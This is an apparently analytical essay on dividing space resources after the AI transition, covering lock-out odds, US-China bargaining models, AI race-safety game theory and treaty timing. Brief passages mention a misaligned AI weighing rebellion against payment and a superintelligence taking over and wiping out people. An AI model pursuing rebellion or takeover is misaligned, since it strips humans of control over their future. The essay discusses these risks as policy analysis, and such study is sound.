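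The first mover would also have to hold out for a long time. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A space industry that began at $1 trillion and doubled every year would need almost nine years to match that, and longer if industry on Earth kept growing. For most of that period, it would probably still need chips and spare parts launched from Earth, and rivals could attack the launch sites.

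### Where the 85% and the 5% come from

Stone and colleagues divide the future into three cases. In the baseline case, which they consider about 10% likely, power in space reflects power on Earth. In the serious case, about 85% likely, growth in space compounds into a big lead and lock-out adds a little to it, but a well-resourced follower could still recover. In the decisive case, about 5% likely, hard lock-out gives the first mover a decisive strategic advantage.

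These probabilities are judgments (the paper's phrase is "end up placing"), since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The cost estimates explain the rough split between them. A 5–7% premium is too small to exclude a serious rival, so the decisive case cannot rest on soft lock-out. Hard lock-out is affordable, so it cannot be ruled out, but it works only if the first mover builds the system, keeps it working against every countermeasure, keeps its space industry supplied and then outgrows the world. If each of those four steps had an even chance, given the ones before, the total would be about 6%. That arithmetic is only an illustration, but it shows how a plan can look feasible at every stage and still be unlikely to succeed. The result is also sensitive to the odds assumed for each step, since the total would be 24% at 70% per step and under 1% at 30%.

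The 85% depends instead on growth in space fast enough to compound into a big lead. Anyone persuaded by the economists' and engineers' doubts about rapid automated growth should move much of that 85% to the baseline case.

### The stars may be different

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue separately that other star systems favor the defender, so whoever settles one first could hold it indefinitely. An attacker from another star would have only what it could carry across light years of space, while the defender could draw on its star's whole output. If the defender's industry doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold during a ten-year head start.

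It is plausible but far from certain that the first to settle a star system could hold it against later attackers. At 80% of the speed of light, a one-kilogram projectile carries about 6 × 10¹⁶ joules, the energy of a 14-megaton bomb, and would arrive with little warning. Such projectiles could wreck a planet, but a settlement spread over millions of separate objects would be much harder to destroy, and the survivors might rebuild before anyone came to take their place. Defence seems more likely to succeed against an attacker who wants to use the star system than against one who only wants to destroy it.

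Even if the defender has the advantage, the first to launch may not arrive first. A probe traveling at 99% of the speed of light would reach the star nearest the Sun only about a year sooner than one traveling at 80%. For the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, the difference is about 600,000 years, so a follower with faster probes could leave centuries later and still get there first. An early launch may be enough to secure the nearest stars, but to secure distant galaxies the first mover would also have to stop everyone else from launching.

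Jordan Stone, the lock-out paper's lead author and a PhD student at Imperial College London, thinks this last contest matters little. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, he describes competition first on Earth, then for the Solar System and finally for the stars, and expects the outcome to be settled before the third stage begins. In his account, economic power on Earth matters mainly for winning the second stage or keeping others out of it. He writes that a weaker country might still win the second stage if it already had mines and factories in space, invested on a scale that others thought ruinous, or built up slowly and stealthily while its rivals were fighting for survival.

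One reader in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* could not tell whether settling the Solar System gave the first mover any special advantage, or whether the argument was about fast growth in general. The later lock-out paper partly answers this, in a way that is in some tension with Stone's view of the stars. If the follower can usually recover, the second stage usually ends without an outright winner. A country also does not need most of the Sun's output to compete for other galaxies. A follower with only 1% of it could in theory power a one-kilogram probe to every reachable galaxy in about 25 minutes. The third stage is decided in advance only if someone controls all departures from the Solar System, which would take something like the decisive case.

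If the first mover could not shut out everyone else, several powers would probably launch, and the resulting division of space could become permanent. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes what might happen without rules. Each power would have reason to spend ever more energy on faster probes, and in the worst case the race could consume much of what they were racing for. It could also favor settlers who care only about expanding.

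### What 5% does to the case for urgency

In the most alarming case, the first country into space rules everyone else forever. Stone and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, put the odds of this at about one in twenty. One of them, Moorhouse, also helped write the main argument for acting early. The three cases seem to assume that a large space industry appears, and if there is only an even chance of that, the odds fall to one in forty. The risk could also be higher, because Stone and colleagues say there are other plausible routes from space to a decisive strategic advantage. They leave these aside because lock-out seems the most concrete and concerning. Even a one-in-forty chance of permanent rule by a single power would be among the worst risks any government faces.

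A treaty on sharing asteroids would do little to reduce this risk. The 5% comes from weapons that can stop other countries' launches, so addressing it would take a limit on space-based interceptors or a ban on interfering with civilian rockets. Such an agreement would be urgent whatever happens with AI, since the United States is already pursuing these interceptors. But it would be very hard to get, because Washington wants the interceptors to stop nuclear missiles and is unlikely to give them up over a contest for resources that may be decades away.

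For the division of the Solar System, the 85% is the more important number, and it weakens the case for reaching an agreement quickly. If a well-resourced follower can recover, the United States and China could still strike a bargain after one of them had gone ahead, because each would have something to offer. But if they wait, the follower might have to run an expensive and dangerous race to get back into that position. Very few countries are well-resourced enough to try. For India or Brazil, let alone Kenya, an American or Chinese lead might be permanent even if the other leader could recover from it, so smaller countries have much more reason than the two leaders to want written terms early.

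Settling other star systems remains the most likely way for a first mover to gain an irreversible lead. The deadline for preventing this is the first launch of settlement probes, which requires far more industry in space than a first factory on the Moon.

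## Is agreement easier before anyone knows who will win?

Small countries would gain from written terms at any time. The United States and China are harder to persuade, since whichever comes out ahead will want to keep what it has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even these two might agree to share, provided they do so soon, because it is uncertain who will hold power after the AI transition. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a *veil of ignorance*.

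This is the reasoning behind their proposed deal between the United States and China, in which each prefers a guaranteed 20% of the total to a 20% chance of everything. The deal is possible only while neither knows which of them will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to offer it. (Whether it would honor a deal it had already signed is a separate problem.)

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning within a country. Nearly every American today might agree that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will do more to protect their position, and it will be too late to restrain them.

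### Real and imagined ignorance

The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He thought they would guard against ending up in the worst position. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, imagining someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society. He concluded that a rational person would choose the society with the highest average welfare. Both were thought experiments for testing fairness, and no one has ever made a choice under the conditions they describe.

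The United States and China are ignorant of much less than people behind Rawls's veil would be. Each knows its own wealth and has some idea of its odds, but neither knows who will win. That uncertainty might lead them to strike a bargain even if they care nothing about fairness. But the bargain need not be fair, and Rawls's argument would not justify it. Kenya knows it will not win the race to superintelligence, so on this reasoning the leaders could get its consent by offering almost nothing. Someone behind Rawls's veil would not know whether they were Kenyan or American, so they would want to make sure that Kenyans got a decent share.

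### What each side would accept

Suppose a country estimates its chance of winning at *p* and values a share *s* of the total at *u*(*s*), on a scale where nothing is worth 0 and everything is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, competing is worth *p* to the country, so it should accept any certain share for which *u*(*s*) is at least *p*.

If value rises in proportion to the share, so that *u*(*s*) = *s*, a guaranteed 20% is worth 0.20, the same as a 20% chance of everything. The country therefore gains nothing from a deal.

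Now suppose each extra bit of share is worth less than the last, so that *u*(*s*) = √*s*. A certain 20% is worth √0.20, or about 0.45, while the gamble is still worth 0.20. The country would settle for as little as 4%, because √0.04 = 0.20. In general, the smallest share it would accept is *p*².

A country that gives itself an 80% chance of winning would demand at least 64%. If its rival accepts that its chance is only 20%, the rival needs 4%, and the two have 32% left to bargain over. But if each country believes it has an 80% chance, their demands add up to 128%, and no fixed division can satisfy both.

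When the two agree about the odds, the numbers look like this:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share | Rival's minimum share | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

If they split the remainder evenly, each ends up with a share equal to its chance of winning. So countries with unequal odds can still both gain from a deal, though they will get unequal shares.

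The table also shows the disadvantage of waiting. Suppose the odds are even today, and a breakthrough next year will make one country an 80% favorite, but nobody can tell which. Either way, the amount left to bargain over will fall from 50% to 32%. News sometimes makes a contest closer, but on average it reduces what the two sides can gain by agreeing.

All this assumes that the loser gets nothing. Stone and colleagues think it much more likely that the first mover in space would gain a big lead from which a strong follower could recover. Suppose the winner gets 80% and the loser 20%, as happens when industry doubles every year and one side starts two years ahead. At even odds, competing is worth (√0.8 + √0.2)/2, or about 0.67, so each country would demand at least 45%. That leaves only 10% to bargain over. A deal might also save both sides some of the resources they would spend on racing,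 but it is worth far less as insurance when the loser would still get a share.

### Is a bigger share worth much more?

The square root is only a convenient example. Nobody has measured how governments value asteroids, and the answer changes completely with the assumption.

If resources matter because people can consume them, returns should diminish steeply. A fifth of the Sun's output is nearly four trillion times the energy humanity uses today, and a country with that much would have little obvious use for the other four-fifths. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundance on this scale to make leaders care more about getting through the transition safely and less about the size of their share. They also cite theoretical arguments that people become more averse to catastrophic losses as they get richer.

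Returns could easily diminish faster than the square root implies. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount of welfare. Going from present energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings. If the same assumption holds for energy, and the loser keeps what it has today, an 80% chance of 44 doublings is worth about as much as a guaranteed 35, which would reach roughly 0.2% of the Sun's output. Two rivals who were both 80% sure of winning would together demand less than 0.5% of that output, so their overconfidence would hardly matter.

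But governments also want resources for security, and security depends on what the other side has. If a country with less than half would be at its rival's mercy, a guaranteed 20% is worth almost nothing to it, and it would do better to gamble on winning. No division gives both countries more than half. The promise to respect each other's sovereignty would then matter more than the promise to share, because it would make a smaller share safe to accept.

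American officials often talk about AI in these terms. The White House's AI plan is called "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, discussing RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), warn against treating AI as a winner-takes-all race. They think countries acting on guesses about the future could easily misread one another. If they are right that a country can survive coming second, governments should be more willing to accept that outcome, but would also have less need for a treaty to insure them against it.

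Some goals don't have diminishing returns to resources. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, or who wants to spread a religion as widely as possible, will value a second galaxy about as much as the first. For them, a guaranteed 20% of all resources is no better than a 20% chance of getting them all. Few governments think this way, but the people or AI systems keenest to reach other galaxies might. In a proposal published by Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that a misaligned AI would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. This training would have little point unless some AIs might not value resources that way already.

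Dislike of the other side is less of an obstacle to agreement than it seems. In a page on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic warns that if China catches up, authoritarian governments could shape the rules for AI and automate repression at scale. An American who believes this may not want to guarantee China a 20% share, but refusing would replace that share with some chance that China gets everything. If that chance is also 20% and the harm is proportional to China's share, the two options are equally bad on average. At the same odds, if total control by one government is more than five times as bad as control of a fifth, the guarantee is safer.

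### What rivals believe about their chances

Rivals who are moderately overconfident can agree on a division, unlike those in the 128% example. With square-root values, two rivals could each believe they had a 70% chance of winning, which can't be true of both, and their demands would still add up to only 98%. If each believed their chance was above about 71%, no fixed division would satisfy both. Mutual optimism of this kind is also a standard explanation for why some lawsuits go to trial and some wars begin.

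MacAskill and Moorhouse's deal has an advantage here because it doesn't have to fix the shares in advance. Each country promises to hand over part of the total *if it wins*. Suppose the promise is 10%. A country that gives itself an 80% chance of winning values the deal at 0.8 × √0.9 + 0.2 × √0.1, or about 0.82, which is slightly more than the 0.80 it expects from competing. So two rivals that are each 80% confident of winning could both sign. Each expects to win, and would be giving up only a little of a very large total to insure against losing.

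The amount a country will promise falls quickly as it becomes surer of winning. On the same assumptions, a country that gives itself an 80% chance would promise at most about 22% of the total, and one that gives itself a 90% chance would promise less than 5%. The 20% in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example would therefore be acceptable to the first country but not to the second.

Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to agree on the odds. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. That figure uses public release dates, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the article adds two months to the lead. Chinese officials who see only the released models could underestimate the American lead.

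MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could help with this. Each side's negotiator could share that side's secrets with the other negotiator, and both could then forget everything except the agreed terms. But both governments would have to trust the software, and by the time AI could do this well, one side might be so likely to win that it wouldn't promise much.

American policymakers may have too little confidence in their country's lead in AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or even winning. When Qian asked how large a lead would let the United States slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

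In the bargaining model, pessimism about winning makes agreement easier. If the United States gives itself a 60% chance and China gives itself 30%, they demand only 36% and 9%. But Qian finds that anxiety leads people to insist on getting further ahead first. A government that thinks another year of export controls will improve its odds has a reason to put off talks, and if the controls work, it will have less reason to offer anything when talks begin.

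### How uneven the contest already is

The argument for acting early is weaker if one country is already far ahead, and the best evidence that one is comes from computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He considers this a lead of several years, and more important than a few months' lead in research, because computing power can run AI researchers and workers once AI can do those jobs.

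Other figures also put the United States ahead of China in computing power. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, cites Epoch AI research that the United States received about 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78%. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. This estimate compares labs rather than countries, so it does not contradict Parrack's figure.

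The United States has a ninefold lead in computing power but a much smaller lead in results. If the odds of winning were proportional to computing power, it would have about a 90% chance, and 18% of the total would be left to bargain over. But in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking of language models, according to Stanford University's AI Index (reported in Fortune, 2026). The Institute for Progress thinks American labs' advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese labs recover half of that by training on the outputs of American models.

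China could also concentrate its computing power in one project, while American companies divide theirs among many. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed a fivefold American advantage but still predicted that China would be only three to six months behind. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that China had enough chips to match training runs that used about 100,000. It also predicts that training a single leading model could take millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make pooling much less effective.

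Which company will lead in AI is less certain than which country will. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half. American AI companies may therefore have more to gain from promising to share with one another than the United States has from promising to share with China.

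Winning in space would take more than AI, and the contest is more even when the other inputs are counted. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) judges the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and level with China in AI models. It puts China ahead in energy and judges it dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices. According to Fortune, China's figure for industrial robots is nearly nine times the American one. An industrial explosion would need both chips and robots, so the country with more chips would not obviously grow faster.

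Launch is the most one-sided part of the contest. SpaceX already carries most of the mass put into orbit, and since acquiring xAI it also owns an AI lab, so one company could end up leading in both launch and AI. SCSP's *Space Race in the 21st Century* gives a cost of $857 a kilogram for SpaceX's Falcon 9 and $8,571 for China's Long March 2D. This tenfold gap probably overstates the difference in what customers pay, because SpaceX's listed price works out to $3,000 to $4,000 a kilogram, which would make the gap two- or threefold.

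Much of SpaceX's lead also comes from launches for Starlink, its own satellite internet network. Excluding Starlink flights, China launches more rockets than the United States, according to SCSP. On its *American Dynamism* page, the venture capital firm a16z counts 14 organizations that successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, including six Chinese and four American ones. In August 2026, the newsletter Faster, Please! listed headlines about two Chinese companies landing reusable rockets. Abramson, Blanc and colleagues (2026) write in *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* that the American military advantage in space has been eroding as China invests more. Starship could widen the American lead again if it works as planned.

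The United States is clearly the favorite, but a 70% to 80% chance of winning seems easier to defend than 90%. At those odds, 32% to 42% of the total is left to bargain over, and both sides could gain substantially.

Splitting the difference, however, would give China 20% to 30%, and governments resent treaties that formally give them less than their rivals. In 1922 Japan accepted a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would withdraw. If each side instead promised to share a fixed part if it won, the same terms would apply to both countries, even if everyone knew which was more likely to win and have to share.

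### Giving away distant galaxies

80,000 Hours argues that nations should discount distant gains, and this argument works even if everyone knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of disappearing each century, and humanity has a 1% chance. After a thousand years, the country has about an 11% chance of still existing, and humanity about 90%. A probe would take more than 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so a government has almost no selfish reason to insist on a share of it. The government might instead vote for whatever rule is best for everyone and get some credit for cooperating.

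This reasoning suits other galaxies better than the Solar System, because a government that expects to mine asteroids within decades will not give them away. The veil of ignorance suits the Solar System better, because a government that cares nothing about Andromeda has no use for insurance against losing it. 80,000 Hours adds that it is "not obvious this is borne out in practice".

AI could also make governments less willing to concede. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime might use it to last indefinitely, with automated forces that always stay loyal and AI systems that preserve its values. Rulers who expected their state to last for millions of years would have much less reason to discount what happens then, so they might want the distant galaxies that AI brings within reach.

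The most serious problem is still that governments may easily break a promise that was easy to make. By the time probes are ready to launch, a government could gain a galaxy by breaking the promise, but would get only the same modest credit as before for keeping it. Such a clause is still worth having if advocates can get it without conceding anything. But they would be making a mistake if they gave up a limit on weapons in orbit, which governments care about today, in exchange for a promise about galaxies.

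## Could promises to share space calm the race to build AI?

A deal to share space would insure the United States and China against losing the race. It might also make both of them less likely to build dangerous AI. A government or company can move faster if it spends less on testing and safeguards, and this is more tempting the worse it is to come second. If the loser still gets a large share of everything beyond Earth, there is less reason to cut corners to win.

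### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this idea into a simple game in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

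A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

If two teams know nothing about either side's capability and have chosen the same *s*, either one can raise its chance of winning by ε/μ by cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/μ. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/2 on average. Neither team wants to change its safety once the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(2*e*), or at full safety if that exceeds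 1. With μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum (*e* = 1), *s* is one half, and there is an even chance of disaster.

If each team knows both capabilities, the stronger one wins, but its lead, Δ, limits how safe it can be. The weaker team can overtake by choosing a safety level just over Δ below the leader's level, *s*. To make that unattractive, the leader must keep *s* − Δ, the weaker team's payoff from overtaking, no higher than (1 − *e*)*s*, its payoff from losing. So the leader's safety level can be at most Δ/*e*. For two teams and μ = 1, the average risk of disaster is *e* − *e*²/3, or two-thirds at full enmity.

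### How a pledge lowers enmity

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a sharing pledge to this game. The winner gives part of the prize to good causes, but only if every competitor has signed the pledge. This makes winning worth less, and it makes losing less bad because the losers care about some of those causes. The teams then behave exactly as they would with less enmity between them.

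Promising a share directly to the loser has the same effect. Suppose enmity is 1, so that losing is worth nothing, and each side promises the other 20% if it wins. If value is proportional to the share, success is now worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser. Only the ratio of these values affects how much risk the teams take, so the new enmity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If value is instead the square root of the share, as in the bargaining model, the loser's share is worth half as much as the winner's, and enmity falls to 0.5.

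The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when μ = 1.

| What each team knows | No pledge | 20% pledge, proportional values | 20% pledge, square-root values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 56% | 42% |

The pledge helps least when each team knows only its own capability. A team that knows it is weak gives up little by taking risks, because the risks matter only if it wins, which is unlikely. Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real AI developers, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts.

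If value is proportional to the share, the size of the prize makes no difference, and promising a fifth of a galaxy would calm the race no more than promising a fifth of an island. The size of space helps only if returns diminish steeply. If each doubling of energy use is worth the same, a loser with a fifth of the Sun's output is almost 42 doublings above today's use, and the winner is almost 44 above. Enmity then drops below 0.05, as does the risk of disaster when both racers' capabilities are known. This is probably the best argument for including space in a pledge, but governments may not value energy that way.

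A country can also gain from a pledge here even without diminishing returns, which was impossible in the bargaining model. Suppose a leader has a lead of 0.5 over a rival with full enmity. Without a pledge, it has to run a 50% risk of disaster to stay ahead. If it promises the rival a third of the prize, enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader can stay ahead with no risk of disaster. It then gets two-thirds of the prize for certain instead of a 50% chance of all of it, while the rival gets a third instead of nothing.

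Bova and colleagues similarly find that companies have more reason to sign as the race becomes more dangerous. They also find that companies often have more reason to sign after everyone's capability is known than before it is, which counts against the argument that the deal must come early. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already be completely safe, because it would give up part of the prize and get nothing in return. If American computing power amounts to a lead of that size, then in this model the United States has no reason to offer China anything.

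### Who would promise what to whom

The deal between the United States and China in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is symmetrical, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a one-sided promise. The leading power would promise to share "power and benefits" with the laggards after reaching human-level AI, rather than use its advantage to dismantle their competing efforts. In return, the laggards would let it keep its lead, so it could go slowly through the most dangerous period. They don't mention space here, but the promise would presumably cover it, since nearly all resources are there. Elsewhere, they say that early agreements on space could make trade and cooperation more attractive than going rogue for "a shot at domination".

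Nick Bostrom, one of the three people who devised the race model, proposed a broader commitment in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under his *common good principle*, superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Any developer or government could adopt it. The principle would cover space along with everything else superintelligence makes possible, but it doesn't specify how much anyone would get, so a country that expected to lose the race could not tell from the principle alone what it would receive.

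*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) offers a much more precise model for companies. It proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, owes about $488 billion.

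Signing the clause costs a company little while such profits are unlikely. If the company has a 1% chance of owing that $488 billion every year from 2060, the expected cost in 2019 is about $649 million after discounting, only 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Some critics would prefer that governments tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that a clause needs the consent of a few companies rather than political majorities, and that its benefits could cross borders. They do not mention space, but profits from an asteroid mine would presumably count if the signatory earned them itself, though perhaps not if it had put the mine in a separate company.

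These terms would do little to calm a race. The company in the example gives away just under 10% of its profits. Even if its competitors valued the donations as highly as their own profits, Bova and colleagues' formula implies that enmity would fall by only about a tenth. They find that an early clause can guarantee full safety only if companies pledge the entire prize. That may be more realistic than it sounds, since a company that thinks the prize very unlikely gives up little by pledging all of it, but shareholders would dislike such a pledge.

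### Motives that a share of space does not touch

Governments and companies also race for other reasons. Suppose space is half of what a government wants from winning, and the other half is security, prestige and profits in the next few years, which the winner won't share. With square-root values, a 20% pledge on space then lowers enmity from 1 to 0.76 rather than to 0.5. If space is a tenth of what the government wants, enmity stays above 0.95, and the risk of disaster when both capabilities are known falls from 67% to 65%. Few governments today seem likely to give even a tenth of the weight to asteroids, and galaxies probably matter to them even less.

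Fear of domination is the hardest of these motives to offset. A share of asteroids will not reassure a country that expects a victorious rival to rule it, because the country would keep that share only as long as the rival allowed. A promise to respect its sovereignty would probably do more to slow the race, but such a promise has no particular connection with space.

Near-term profit gives companies, more than governments, a reason to race even if they have promised to share space. If an AI company skips a month of testing and releases a model before its competitor does, it gains customers this year, whatever it has promised about 2050. Bova and colleagues instead assume that companies cut corners to win the windfall. Companies also decide how much testing to do, so a pledge between governments affects safety only if governments control what the companies release.

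A laggard may also place very little value on the promise. Space industry might not become large until 20 to 25 years after AI can run it. At 10% a year, the discount rate O'Keefe and colleagues use for internet software companies, a payment due in 25 years is worth about 9% of its face value. Governments can be more patient, but they must also consider whether the winner would keep its promise. If each side thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other would, the 20% pledge lowers enmity only to 0.875 with square-root values, and the risk falls from 67% to 62%.

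The pledge might add nothing even if everyone believed it. In Stone and colleagues' most likely case, a strong follower could recover from the first mover's lead in space. If the follower would end up with 20% anyway, promising it 20% would not reduce enmity.

### Drawing attention to the prize

A pledge to share space could even make the race more dangerous. Suppose two governments have never thought about space, and each regards the other's victory as 30% as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 0.3) because it expects to do reasonably well in second place. If both sides' capabilities are known, the risk of disaster is 27%. Diplomats then persuade both governments that the Solar System is worth as much as everything else at stake, and that the winner will keep 80% of it and give the loser the rest. If the value of space is proportional to the share received, winning is now worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.8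 and losing 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Losing is now worth only half as much as winning, so enmity rises to 0.5 and the risk to 42%, even though both sides fully trust the promise.

In this example, negotiations help only if the loser's share of space exceeds about 41%. An equal split between the two governments would make winning worth 1.5 and losing worth 1.2, which would lower enmity to 0.2 and the risk to 19%. Steeply diminishing returns would lower the 41% threshold, and governments may realize how much there is to win even without negotiations. Still, advocates who want to calm the AI race have reason to ask for nearly equal shares, or else to say little about how much there is to win.

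Bova and colleagues acknowledge the worry that describing AI development as a race may encourage one, and they mostly write of "competition" instead. Advocates of space governance can't choose milder words as easily, because their case for acting early depends on convincing officials that the resources are enormous and that someone may soon take them.

### What governments offered in 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on advanced AI. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical. The two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Exchanging views on benefits does not commit either country to sharing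 them, and neither description mentions space.

Later statements kept to the same narrow agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

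Prominent figures in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation of AI in the weeks before the summit. Regulation or a slower pace could make AI safer without any sharing, but a laggard has less reason to slow down if doing so would only preserve the leader's advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse's one-sided promise would give the laggard more reason to slow down. The reports of the summit and its aftermath describe no offer by a government or an AI company to share AI's gains with a rival, and no offer that concerns space.

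China has been more active with other countries. Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Such partnerships could spread the benefits of AI, but they would reduce American hostility only if the US government much preferred gains for those countries to gains for China.

The dialogue might still calm the race a little. Armstrong and colleagues list building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims among the ways to reduce enmity, and better testing methods could reduce the time that safety takes. The two governments can also strike reciprocal bargains when what they exchange is tangible. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the same summit produced an arrangement for mutual tariff cuts covering $30 billion of trade. Washington could make a promise about asteroids more easily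 than one about technology, because it would not have to hand over any chips or models. But Beijing would gain nothing from the promise for decades, and meanwhile would have little reason to slow down.

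## Should the rules be settled now or after the AI transition?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse count space governance among the problems where some opportunities will close before superintelligence can help. Governments might prefer to leave space alone until the AI race is over, because a promise about asteroids would do little to slow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it often makes sense to put off a problem until AI can help. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, money spent on searching for drugs by hand today helps only until that AI arrives.

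### The case for waiting

Aligned superintelligence (which does what people want it to) would probably write better space law than today's diplomats, and could make that law harder to break. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect AI to help countries commit to agreements, perhaps through "treaty bots" that enforce a deal between two governments. They also expect it to let each side check the other's compliance without either revealing its secrets. A treaty signed before these tools exist could not rely on them.

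Even people who have planned the division of space in detail concede much of this. *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, everyone receives tradable rights to a part of the universe. One reader asked why the delegates didn't have their AI advisers work out the underlying ethical questions before negotiating. One of the scenario's writers replied that this was basically the right move, and that the details were there to make a good outcome concrete. The writer added that AI this good at philosophy may be very hard to build.

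If superintelligence turns out misaligned, people won't decide how space is divided. *On owning galaxies* argues that many possible goals would lead a superintelligence to wipe people out, and that debates about how to share galaxies fairly show a lack of imagination. This objection lowers the value of early rules in proportion to the risk. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30% should value a space treaty at 70% of its value without that risk, while someone who puts it at 95% has little reason to draft one.

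Later events might also override an early treaty, an effect called *washout*. 80,000 Hours thinks this is more likely the further away large-scale settlement is, and especially likely if transformative AI changes governments and society first. For example, if a treaty has a 1% chance of becoming irrelevant each year, it has an 82% chance of still mattering after twenty years. If one of those two decades instead contains a century's worth of change, and the risk rises to match, the treaty faces the equivalent of 110 years of risk and its chance of still mattering falls to 33%.

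The opposite danger is that a bad early rule lasts. *Carving up the future* recounts that within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the Americas, without maps or agreement that he had found a new continent. Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of the line they drew. An agreement in 2030 to divide the Solar System could rest on equally poor knowledge. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that if people can buy one another's galaxies, differences in wealth from before the AI transition will become permanent rights over the universe.

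These two objections can both hold, because some early rules could lose their effect while others last forever. Powerful countries have the most say over which rules survive, and they would be tempted to drop early rules that work against them and keep those that favor them. If they did, the unfair rules would last longest.

Governments also don't yet know which beings will have claims to space. Probes to other stars would carry no living people, so the first inhabitants might be digital minds (AI systems or software copies of people). Nobody has settled whether digital minds would have rights. If a treaty gave every person an equal share and copies counted as people, whoever made the most copies of themselves would get most of the universe. Limiting shares to biological humans, however, might leave out nearly everyone who ever lived beyond Earth.

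### Which opportunities close

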